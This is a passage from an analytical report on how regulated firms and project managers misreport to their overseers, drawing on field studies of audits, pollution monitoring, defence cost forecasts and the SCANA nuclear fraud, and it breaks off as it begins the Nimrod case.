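Although weak controls seem to go with biased reports, Keil and colleagues found that more auditing can backfire. They studied nine IT projects in one American state, where the legislature had created an independent board to oversee large projects. Agencies couldn't get state money for such a project without the board's certification, which the board could withdraw. Its quality-assurance staff checked the agencies' monthly reports. The board was therefore much closer to a regulator than the executives in the other studies were, although it also sponsored the research.

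The researchers spent ten months in the field and interviewed 95 people, some more than once. MIT Sloan Management Review described the results while the manuscript was still unpublished, and a peer-reviewed journal published it in December 2014.

They describe a cycle in which managers found the auditors' questions unfair or useless and so disclosed as little as possible. The auditors noticed the gaps, blamed them on incompetence or deceit, and asked more questions, which made the managers even more guarded.

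The main example is a statewide system for police, fire and rescue services, meant for more than 50,000 users. The distrust began before the project. A former head of IT at the agency had built another system without asking the board to certify it. The board found out just before the launch and questioned her successor in public. Managers on the new project believed that the board was still punishing them. When an auditor asked one of them whether he had a schedule showing which counties would get the system next, he said no, although the team knew which counties came next and just hadn't set the dates. The agency's head soon heard that the team had no schedule at all. A senior colleague explained, "We did not want to answer their questions because of who they are." The board eventually withdrew its certification of the whole project and certified only a planning process.

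Teams on other projects found various ways to keep trouble out of sight:

- One reported missed deadlines without explaining them. By the time the software supplier had delivered 10% of the functions, the state had paid out half of the supplier's budget.
- One removed functions from each release so that it could deliver on time, and left the cuts out of its status reports.
- One declared a system complete with about $150,000 of work still to do, and moved that work into later "phases" too small for the board to oversee.
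- One told the board that it needed $500,000 for data, then spent some of the money on hardware and training.
- One supplied a training plan from which a careful reader could calculate that the deadline was impossible, but did not list this as a risk.

Most of these are selective omissions, but declaring unfinished work complete is falsification, even if the team intends to finish it. The training plan is harder to classify because the board had all the facts. The supervisor had left the arithmetic to the auditors, who hadn't done it.

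The auditors knew that they were missing things. Two of them rated their confidence in the monthly reports from 33 projects at between 40% and 90%, most often 70%. These ratings measure only the auditors' suspicions, and the auditors did not always suspect the right projects. For example, one assured the researchers that the team that had asked for the data money hadn't tried to hide anything.

The claim that auditing caused the evasion is harder to establish. Keil and colleagues saw the full cycle in five projects, but some of the others don't fit it well. The team that falsely called its system complete faced few questions from auditors, so heavy scrutiny can't explain that case. The team with the unexplained delays changed its reporting when the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, and the auditors later reduced their scrutiny. On another project, the auditors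 angered managers by insisting on attending monthly meetings, yet the researchers found no misreporting. The staff there had agreed with the auditors on what the reports should contain. The study also had no comparison group of unaudited projects, and managers who had been evasive had a reason to blame the auditors for it. Keil and colleagues claim only that scrutiny can make reporting worse, and they warn against concluding that organisations should audit less.

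The auditors mostly read reports and asked managers about them, which gave managers good reason to work on the wording. Interviewees on the project with the shrinking releases believed that the auditors checked only whether something had arrived on each due date. The auditors kept their list of more than 100 checks secret because they expected managers to tailor their reports to it. Keil and colleagues suggest that both sides should reveal their methods to each other, though they haven't tested this. The auditors' fear is reasonable when the checks concern the report. Revealing the checks would be less of a problem if the auditors tested the software itself, because a team that knew which functions would be tested would still have to deliver them.

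## Field studies that compare reports with independent measurements

Researchers can test a report more directly by having someone with no stake in the result repeat the measurement than by asking managers about it. This is difficult for a half-finished software project but fairly easy for smoke and waste water, so much of the best field evidence comes from pollution control.

### Environmental audits in Gujarat

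*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses its own auditor and pays it directly. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes air and water samples, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator.

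The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. A plant whose report showed a violation risked a fine or closure.

Audit prices suggested that these rules weren't working. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave the reports only a token review.

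The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system, while the other 240 carried on as before. The reform made four changes:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- *Central payment.* The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a pool of research funds, which covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
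- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year only, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

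Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The researchers didn't warn those plants' auditors or give the results to the regulator, so the comparison shows what auditors reported when they had no reason to expect a second measurement.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit, so the bunching in the auditors' reports did not reflect plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply.

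The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the auditors seem to have made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the auditors did this because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample. Reporting a measurement that was never made is falsification.

The study covered eight pollutants in all. This table compares the two systems near the end of the second year:

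| | Ordinary system: auditors | Ordinary system: back-checks | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The percentages in the first row are approximate because they are sums of the study's regression estimates. In the ordinary system, auditors reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The reform cut this gap by 81%, to about 5 points. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks did, so some false reporting continued.

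Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant was in the reformed system. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, a firm's honesty depended a good deal on who paid it and who might check its work, whereas surveys of project managers had linked misreporting to personal traits such as ambition.

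Part of the gap may reflect real differences in pollution between days. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their filters or run the boiler less that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But given the bunching and the low prices, invented readings more likely explain most of the gap. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and these may have included some of the worst polluters. The share was similar in both groups, and the main results on false compliance held when the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that did and didn't file.

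### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution, 0.05 standard deviations, was too small to distinguish from chance.

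A few very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of this result. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the overall fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants only slightly over the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. More accurate audit reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

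### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes. No group had only back-checks or only central payment, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also expected some of the changes to fail without the others. With higher pay alone, an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant, and still invent readings. Back-checks alone would leave auditors competing for plants that wanted a lenient report. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was still too low to pay for the measurements.

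There is limited evidence about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the ordinary system reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

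Random assignment also has a weakness that a two-year experiment might not reveal. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies firms assigned to run air-monitoring stations in Chinese cities. Recorded air pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. The timing suggests that a city can win over a monitor it didn't choose by giving it other work, although the air may really have improved. An overseer who assigns auditors may therefore need to restrict what else they can sell to the developer.

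### Self-reported toxic releases

American factories report their releases of listed chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions in these reports with chemical concentrations at monitors run by the Environmental Protection Agency. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors didn't always show similar drops.

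A mismatch of this kind is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a failed back-check in Gujarat. A monitor some distance away also picks up chemicals from other sources, and factories don't have to measure what they release. According to *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates*, a chapter from the National Academies, they may instead use theoretical calculations or engineering estimates, or subtract the known quantities of a chemical from the total to find what is missing. A factory could honestly report a large drop in releases because it had adopted a better formula.

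De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also looked for statistical signs of unreliable figures, using Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begins with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30% begin with 1, 18% with 2 and fewer than 5% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but only has to grow by 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit.

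People who guess or invent numbers often don't reproduce the pattern of first digits described by Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical have more low first digits than high ones, the amounts that factories report should too. A departure from the pattern suggests that something is wrong with the reports, but it doesn't show which factory is responsible or whether the cause is a lie or a crude estimate. The test also misses some kinds of lie. If every factory reported half its true figure, the reports would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged.

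In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to self-reported lead emissions and concluded that the reports had become more accurate, a result they called a puzzle.

### Pollution on days when monitors are off

An accurate measurement can still mislead if people know when it will happen. The US EPA uses monitors to judge whether each county's air meets national limits on particles. Many monitoring sites operate only one day in six, because this costs about half as much as daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the whole year's dates in advance.

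Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate particle levels on the five days out of every six when sites were not monitored. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and there was no gap after a month of clean air.

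Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it's hard to explain this pattern without the monitoring schedule. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule:

- At sites that measured every day, pollution was no lower on the dates when the one-in-six sites were operating.
- At 490 sites that closed, there had been a gap of about 2.1% while they were running, and it disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on the dates that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others.

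The closures suggest that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days without making up for it later. Sites that measured one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Doubling the frequency of checks might therefore remove most of the problem.

Zou suspects that local governments helped to organise the cuts. Local governments see last month's readings, which factories usually don't, and the EPA can block most highway funding in a county that keeps breaking the limits. They also issue public warnings that urge people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. The warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, but that difference is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so they can't explain much of the gap.

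The monitor readings in this study could all be correct and honestly reported. The effect on the EPA is still much like that of selective omission, because pollution is worse on the days for which it has no readings.

Some monitors may also miss the days with the worst air because someone has switched them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors stopped recording when the local government had forecast bad air. A Jersey City monitor that was already under suspicion recorded 33% less often on such days. They found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

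### Violations that nuclear inspectors miss

Undetected safety violations are harder to count, because there is usually no second measurement. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, reported that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors found 12,170 safety violations at power plants in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, but that total excludes any violations they missed.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used records of more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections and tried to account for violations missing from them. His method later became known as *detection controlled estimation*. Jablonowski and Tolle, in *The Impacts of Supervisor Attributes and Supervision-Related Policies on Safety and Environmental Outcomes*, apply a version of it to oil and gas drilling and illustrate the problem with 100 invented cases. Incidents occur in 14 of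 them, and staff report 10. An analyst who trusts the records counts 10 incidents and 90 uneventful cases, without knowing that four of the 90 had unreported incidents.

Applied to inspections, the method has five steps:

1. The researcher models the chance that a plant has broken a rule, using facts about the plant.
2. The researcher separately models the chance that an inspector will find a violation that exists, using facts about the inspection, such as who carried it out.
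3. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a violation appears in the records. A clean record can mean either that there was no violation or that the inspector missed it.
4. A computer searches for the values in both models that make the actual records most likely.
5. The researcher uses those values to estimate how many clean records hide a violation.

The method needs a factor that affects whether violations are detected but not whether they occur, such as differences between inspectors. Suppose inspectors A and B each do 100 inspections at very similar plants. A finds violations in 30 inspections and B in 15. If the plants are alike, B must be missing at least half of the violations.

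The total is less certain, because A may be missing some violations too. If A catches everything, the 200 inspections involved 60 violations and B missed 15. If A catches only three-quarters, there were 80 violations and the two inspectors missed 35 between them. The comparison gives a minimum, and any higher estimate depends on assumptions about what share of violations the best inspector catches. In a full model, the researcher makes these assumptions indirectly by choosing the mathematical curves in the first two steps.

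Feinstein also accounted for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. He used his models to rank plants by how likely they were to break the rules and to study how much detection rates varied.

The estimates can be wrong if some inspectors get harder plants than others. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that less experienced inspectors are disproportionately sent to US nuclear plants far from the regulator's regional offices. If distant plants also have more violations, inexperienced inspectors could miss some of them, and a simple comparison would make those plants look safer than they are. The method also can't reveal a hazard that every inspector overlooks, because their records wouldn't differ on it.

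### Where the designs agree

All three comparisons with outside measurements suggest that the reported figures understated pollution. Gujarat's auditors reported too many plants as within the limits, American factories reported drops in emissions that monitors didn't always confirm, and the air near American monitors was cleaner on the days when their readings counted. Honest mistakes alone are unlikely to explain all three patterns.

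The inaccuracy was also greatest where it would most help someone appear to comply with the rules. Auditors in Gujarat chose figures just inside the legal limit, and the American pollution gap was large only when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. An average error rate can therefore understate the problem, because reports may be least accurate in the cases an overseer most needs to know about.

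Information was more accurate where checking was closer in both Gujarat and the United States, as economic theory predicts. Some managers of state IT projects became more evasive because of scrutiny, but their auditors relied mostly on what the managers told them, whereas the colleges in Gujarat took their own samples. The Gujarat reform also changed who paid the auditors, so the experiment doesn't show that more checking would have been enough on its own.

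The studies don't establish a typical rate of misreporting that an overseer could apply elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues chose a system that everyone involved already distrusted, and they warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The size of the inaccuracy probably also depends on how much effort it takes to produce. An auditor can easily invent a reading, but cleaning up a county's air for a day takes effort, which may be why the American gap was usually small.

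### From emissions to safety arguments

Emissions are unusually easy to check. Two teams can sample the same chimney a few days apart with the same equipment and compare their readings with a legal limit. Repeating the measurement is also cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on cleaner equipment.

An overseer could independently check some claims in a safety case by repeating a random sample of the developer's valve tests, or rerunning some of its calculations, without saying in advance which ones. But the conclusion of a safety case is often a judgement, such as that a serious accident is extremely unlikely or that the developer has considered every important hazard. Nobody can measure a yearly risk of one in ten million by watching a single reactor for a few years.

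This makes the Gujarat remedies harder to copy. Two competent engineers can read the same safety case and honestly disagree, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was untruthful. Paying reviewers for accuracy would also be risky. With no measurement to compare them against, the overseer could reward them only for agreeing with a second reviewer. Reviewers would then have a reason to guess what the second reviewer would say, and one who noticed an unusual hazard might lose money by reporting it.

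Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the developer. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for a few hundred fairly similar plants. Only a few outside experts may understand a new reactor design or weapons system, and many of them may have worked for the developer or hope to do so.

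## Programme records that compare reported progress with the outcome

Researchers can use the records of large programmes to check developers' reports. For years, the developer reports how much work it has finished and what it expects the whole job to cost. When the job ends, researchers can compare those forecasts with the final cost.

### How developers measure progress

Contractors on large American defence projects track their progress with a method called *earned value*. Before work starts, the contractor divides the job into small packages and gives each one a budget and a date. It then keeps three running totals, which Christensen, in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, defines under slightly different names:

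- *Planned value* is the budget for all the work that the contractor should have finished by now.
- *Earned value* is the budget for the work that it has finished.
- *Actual cost* is what it spent on that finished work.

If earned value is below planned value, the work is late. Dividing earned value by actual cost gives the *cost index*. An index of 0.8 means that each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work. If the remaining work continues at the same index, the final cost will be the total budget divided by the index.

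Suppose a programme has a budget of $1,000 million and should be half finished by now. The contractor has spent $560 million and finished 40% of the work, so the earned value is $400 million, the cost performance index is 0.71 and the forecast final cost is $1,400 million. If the contractor claims to have finished 50%, the earned value rises to $500 million and the forecast falls to $1,120 million. Overstating progress by ten percentage points therefore hides $280 million of the forecast overrun and makes a late programme appear to be on schedule.

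This forecast always equals the money spent divided by the share of work finished, so an overclaim distorts it most when that share is small. Here is the same programme at three stages, with the contractor overclaiming by ten points each time:

| Work finished | Work claimed | Spent so far | True forecast | Reported forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $140 million | $1,400 million | $700 million |
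| 40% | 50% | $560 million | $1,400 million | $1,120 million |
| 80% | 90% | $1,120 million | $1,400 million | $1,244 million |

At the first stage, the contractor appears to be heading for a large saving. An accurate forecast would be most useful then, because the customer could still cancel the programme cheaply.

An overseer can check spending against invoices. The share of work finished is harder to check, especially in design, where engineers may have to redo a drawing the contractor has already counted as finished.

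### Forecasts on completed defence contracts

*Cost overrun optimism* (Christensen, 1994) compared cost forecasts with results on 64 completed US defence contracts from a Pentagon database of more than 500. The contracts ran at various times between 1971 and 1991. On average they finished 18% over budget, and the worst finished 109% over. The budget covered all authorised work, so these figures exclude any extra cost from work the customer added later.

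Christensen compared the average overrun so far, at each tenth of the way through a contract, with the final overrun predicted by the contractor and by the government office managing the contract. From the 10% point onwards, both predicted a final overrun smaller than the overrun so far, and the contractors were more optimistic than the government offices. The results were similar for all three armed services, for aircraft, ships and ground weapons, and for both development and production.

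A contractor can reduce its current overrun only by doing the remaining work for less than budgeted, which rarely happened. In his companion analysis of 64 contracts, Christensen found that overruns tended to grow as work went on. He also cites two earlier studies in which a contract's cost index changed by no more than 10% once the work was 20% complete, and usually for the worse. Dividing the budget by the index therefore gives an estimate of final cost that is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

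The 1994 study has some weaknesses. Christensen's statistical tests compared the predicted overruns with the overruns to date, not with the final overruns, although the average predictions were also below the average final overruns. He chose the contracts by judgement, not at random. He also could not tell what the forecasters privately believed, so some of the optimism may have been honest error.

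Sincere error does not seem to explain this fully, though, because managers kept predicting recoveries for two decades while their own departments' records showed how rare recoveries were. Christensen thought that programme managers were advocates for their programmes and that some of them suppressed bad news. This would fit software managers' admissions that they slant their reports mostly towards good news. It would also explain why the government offices were optimistic, since a cancelled programme would have hurt them too.

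### The Navy's A-12 aircraft

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In April 1990 it was 37% complete and $459 million over budget, but the contractors predicted a final overrun of only $354 million. Their cost index was 0.77, which means they were getting 77 cents' worth of work for each dollar spent. Their prediction required them to get more than a dollar's worth for each remaining dollar. If the index had stayed at 0.77, the final overrun would have been about $1,240 million. By September the index had fallen to 0.72.

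The Pentagon had a team that specialised in spotting this kind of problem, but the A-12 was so secret that the team couldn't see its data. Wayne Abba, one of the team's analysts, recounts the team's review in Abba (2026), *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, adapted from his 1991 paper. The team gained access on 26 March 1990, after the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered a review of major aircraft programmes. By 4 April it had concluded that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling, above which the contractors had to pay, by at least $1 billion, and had briefed John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition.

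Betti phoned the two companies. General Dynamics said costs might exceed the ceiling by $100–300 million, which it could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas said they wouldn't exceed it. Betti thought the team's leader was very knowledgeable but new to the A-12, and gave more weight to the Navy and the contractors. He told Cheney that the programme had a cost risk and a tight schedule but no specific problem, and on 26 April Cheney announced that it would continue. About a month later, the contractors admitted that the aircraft would be a year late and wouldn't meet some of its specifications, and that they couldn't absorb the overrun. Secrecy had therefore kept the analysts away from the data and then made them look inexperienced when they finally saw it.

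The Navy asked Chester Beach to find out why its briefings had been so wrong. He tested the official forecasts against ones calculated from the contract's own cost and schedule data. Christensen, in *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost*, notes that the Pentagon had developed one such method from its experience with hundreds of earlier contracts. Beach reported in November 1990 that the contractors' accounting systems were excellent and that the analysts had read them correctly. The bad news had weakened on its way up:

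- The Navy's cost analyst put a single forecast based on the cost index in her written reports, not her own best judgement. Her supervisor said this gave the programme manager more flexibility in how he presented the programme.
- The programme manager predicted a slightly larger overrun than the contractors did, but still a smaller one than the programme already had.
- An admiral held back the unfavourable figures because he didn't want to distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

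This could happen without anyone falsifying the accounts. When Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, he complained that nobody could tell him what it would cost. Christensen points out that many estimates existed, some more than $1 billion higher than the official ones.

The Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another. It also reassigned the programme manager but left him on the list for promotion to admiral. Betti resigned after the Pentagon's inspector general criticised him for not reconciling the conflicting forecasts. The contractors fought the cancellation in court and settled only in 2014. Abba isn't a neutral witness, because his office made the billion-dollar forecast and he later testified for the government. However, he relies on Beach's report for the main points.

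Abba credits the scandal with making managers take cost data more seriously. He reports that by April 2000 the 115 largest defence contracts were 5.5% over budget. Those contracts were only 60% complete on average, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Christensen's 18%. Better reporting also may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Two reactors in South Carolina

In both of those examples the overseer was a customer, but SCANA, a South Carolina utility, misled a regulator. It began building two reactors at its V.C. Summer plant in 2013 and abandoned both in July 2017, after the project had cost about $9 billion. The main body it misled was the state's Public Service Commission, an economic regulator that set SCANA's electricity prices, not the safety regulator.

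Most of the details come from *Complaint* (2020), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, accused SCANA and two executives of fraud. The executives were Kevin Marsh, the chief executive, and Stephen Byrne, who ran nuclear operations. A complaint gives only the accuser's side, but this one quotes extensively from the company's memos, emails and meeting notes.

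State law allowed SCANA to charge customers for the project's financing costs during construction, as long as the commission approved and the company managed the work prudently. SCANA had to file quarterly progress reports, and another state agency, the Office of Regulatory Staff, monitored construction. SCANA was counting on $1.4 billion in federal tax credits, which it could claim only for reactors producing power by 1 January 2021. SCANA therefore had more to gain by making the project look on time than by making its costs look high.

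In March 2015, SCANA asked the commission to approve new completion dates of June 2019 for the first reactor, Unit 2, and June 2020 for Unit 3. The dates came from Westinghouse, the lead contractor, and depended on each task taking 1.15 times the planned hours of labour, but in February tasks had taken 2.37 times the planned hours.

On 28 April, Byrne's nuclear team sent him a memorandum to prepare Marsh for a meeting with the head of Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that owned 45% of the project. According to the memorandum, Westinghouse had "no credibility for developing a realistic schedule". Workers had finished less than 8% of the direct construction work in the past two years and would have to work more than four times as fast to finish 84% in the next four and a half. When an executive asked how this fitted with the March petition, a member of the nuclear team replied that it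 couldn't be made to fit and was "more like a tale of two projects".

Four weeks later, on 26 May, Byrne and Marsh submitted written testimony to the commission. Byrne said the June dates were "the best and most definitive forecast" available, and Marsh said they reflected the best information available. Both stood by their testimony at a hearing in July. In September the commission approved the dates, citing that testimony, and separately allowed SCANA to raise its rates by over $64 million a year.

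### The Bechtel report

By then SCANA had hired Bechtel, a large engineering company, to assess the project for $1 million. Bechtel presented its findings to Marsh and Byrne on 22 October 2015. The table compares them with the dates that SCANA gave to the commission and with the ones it announced when it gave up:

| Source of the dates | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original contract, 2008 | April 2016 | January 2019 |
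| SCANA's testimony, May 2015 | June 2019 | June 2020 |
| Bechtel's findings, October 2015 | December 2020 to August 2021 | June 2022 to June 2023 |
| SCANA's testimony, November 2015 | August 2019 | August 2020 |
| SCANA's own estimate, July 2017 | December 2022 | March 2024 |

Even on Bechtel's earliest dates, Unit 2 would qualify for the tax credits with only a month to spare and Unit 3 would miss them. Those dates also assumed that SCANA would follow Bechtel's recommendations and that construction would speed up a lot.

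Five days after the presentation, SCANA announced a revised contract with Westinghouse that moved the completion dates by two months. The SEC alleges that Marsh asked Bechtel to delay its written report, and that SCANA's outside lawyer then asked Bechtel to remove the completion dates and much of the criticism of SCANA's management. Bechtel agreed to put the schedule findings in a separate document, and its final report of February 2016 omitted them.

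Being paid by SCANA doesn't seem to have made Bechtel lenient in what it first told the company. But as the client, SCANA could decide what went into the final report and who saw it.

On 19 November 2015, a week after Bechtel had drafted its report, Marsh and Byrne testified to the commission again. Marsh said he still believed the reactors would be finished in time for the tax credits. Byrne gave the new August dates. A month earlier, he had written a document titled "No Faith in Schedule Promises" that listed Westinghouse's past promises. Neither man told the commission what Bechtel had found.

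Byrne truthfully stated the August dates in the contract but selectively omitted Bechtel's dates. SCANA made a similar omission in March 2016. When the Office of Regulatory Staff formally asked whether it had hired a project consultant, SCANA named two, who had earned $5,000 and $25,000, but not Bechtel.

Some of Byrne's other statements are better described as optimistic bias. In July 2016 he told a state advisory council, "We think the current schedule is achievable." But that month his own presentation to SCANA's board described a project without a reliable schedule. Westinghouse had finished 3.5% of the work in the first half of 2016, while the schedule required 18%. In August, when SCANA was disputing Westinghouse's bills, Byrne told a dispute panel that the contractor might miss the completion dates and put the tax credits at risk. Because he had a motive to sound pessimistic to the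 panel and confident elsewhere, the internal documents are stronger evidence of what he believed.

SCANA also had trouble getting accurate reports. In April 2016 its nuclear team complained that Westinghouse kept changing its metrics and graphs to hide poor performance. Westinghouse had also reset its baselines so often that nobody could measure progress. At one point workers set a large module in place out of sequence so that Westinghouse could claim a milestone, although the module still needed a lot of work. Forecasts based on earned value calculated from such claims would have been too optimistic.

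### What the overseers suspected

The Office of Regulatory Staff was only partly misled. In June 2016 it drafted a letter telling the governor and a legislative oversight committee that it had "no confidence" that Unit 3 would meet the tax-credit deadline, and it sent the draft to SCANA for comment. In his notes for a conversation with the agency's director, Marsh warned of "devastating results" and shock waves in the financial markets. SCANA proposed milder wording, and the agency left the "no confidence" sentence out of the letter it sent to the committee.

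This was much like what happened to the A-12's cost data, except that here the developer helped edit its overseer's warning. State law required the agency both to represent the public and to advance the interests of utilities. The agency also couldn't use Bechtel's findings, which would have made its doubts much harder to dismiss. In November 2016 the commission approved the August dates, again citing Byrne's testimony.

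Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and SCANA abandoned the project four months later. The Bechtel report became public that September because Santee Cooper had given a copy to the governor and he ordered its release. By then, SCANA's customers had paid over $1 billion in higher rates.

### Admissions and penalties

In September 2017, Marsh and Byrne acknowledged to state legislators that SCANA's own nuclear team had raised the same concerns as Bechtel, but Marsh insisted that SCANA had never given the commission a schedule it didn't believe in. In January 2019, the commission ruled that SCANA had acted imprudently since 12 March 2015 by not disclosing Bechtel's assessment and by misleading the commission, the Office of Regulatory Staff, investors and the public.

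The SEC asked the court for financial penalties, repayment of the gains and a ban on Marsh and Byrne serving as company officers or directors, according to its case summary, *SCANA Corporation, et al* (2020). SCANA settled in December 2020 without admitting or denying the allegations, on terms that included a $25 million civil penalty. In separate criminal cases, Byrne (in 2020) and Marsh (in 2021) pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud. Marsh was sentenced to two years in prison and Byrne to 15 months. Their pleas establish that both men took part in a fraud but don't prove every allegation in the SEC's complaint.

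The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated the safety of the two reactors. The complaint doesn't allege that SCANA misled the NRC, and it doesn't show what the NRC's inspectors knew about the delays. They could have known that the dates were unrealistic and still had no reason to intervene, because slow construction isn't a safety violation and the NRC has no say over a state's electricity prices. Some of the project's problems, such as modules that arrived with quality defects, could have affected safety as well as the schedule, but the case is not evidence that SCANA misreported them to the NRC.

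### Which programmes get studied

People inside both the A-12 and V.C. Summer programmes knew the bad news well before the final decision-makers accepted it. On the contracts that Christensen studied, anyone could have compared the overrun to date with the forecast. These cases suggest that an overseer should ask for the underlying figures and make its own forecast, as the Pentagon's analysts did. It would still need a way to check how much work the developer had actually finished.

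These records are much less useful for estimating how often developers mislead their overseers. Beach investigated the A-12, and the SEC investigated V.C. Summer, because those programmes had gone badly wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programmes mislead their overseers, and that 10% of those collapse, compared with 2% of the candid ones. Investigators who examined only the collapsed programmes would find misreporting in 20 of 36 cases, or 56%, although the true rate was 20%. They would not examine the other 180 programmes that misled their overseers.

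Christensen's sample includes only completed contracts, so it leaves out programmes that the government cancelled, such as the A-12. If cancelled programmes tend to have larger overruns and more optimistic forecasts, his results understate both the overruns and the optimism.

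## Official investigations of safety information given to regulators

The investigations of the A-12 and V.C. Summer were mainly about costs and delivery dates. Investigators have also examined misleading safety information about the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. In all three cases, the people whose job was to check the information accepted it. The US Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, after a similar failure, and the programme checks such information differently.

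### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. In December 2007 the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine how the aircraft had come to fly with this danger and who was responsible. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

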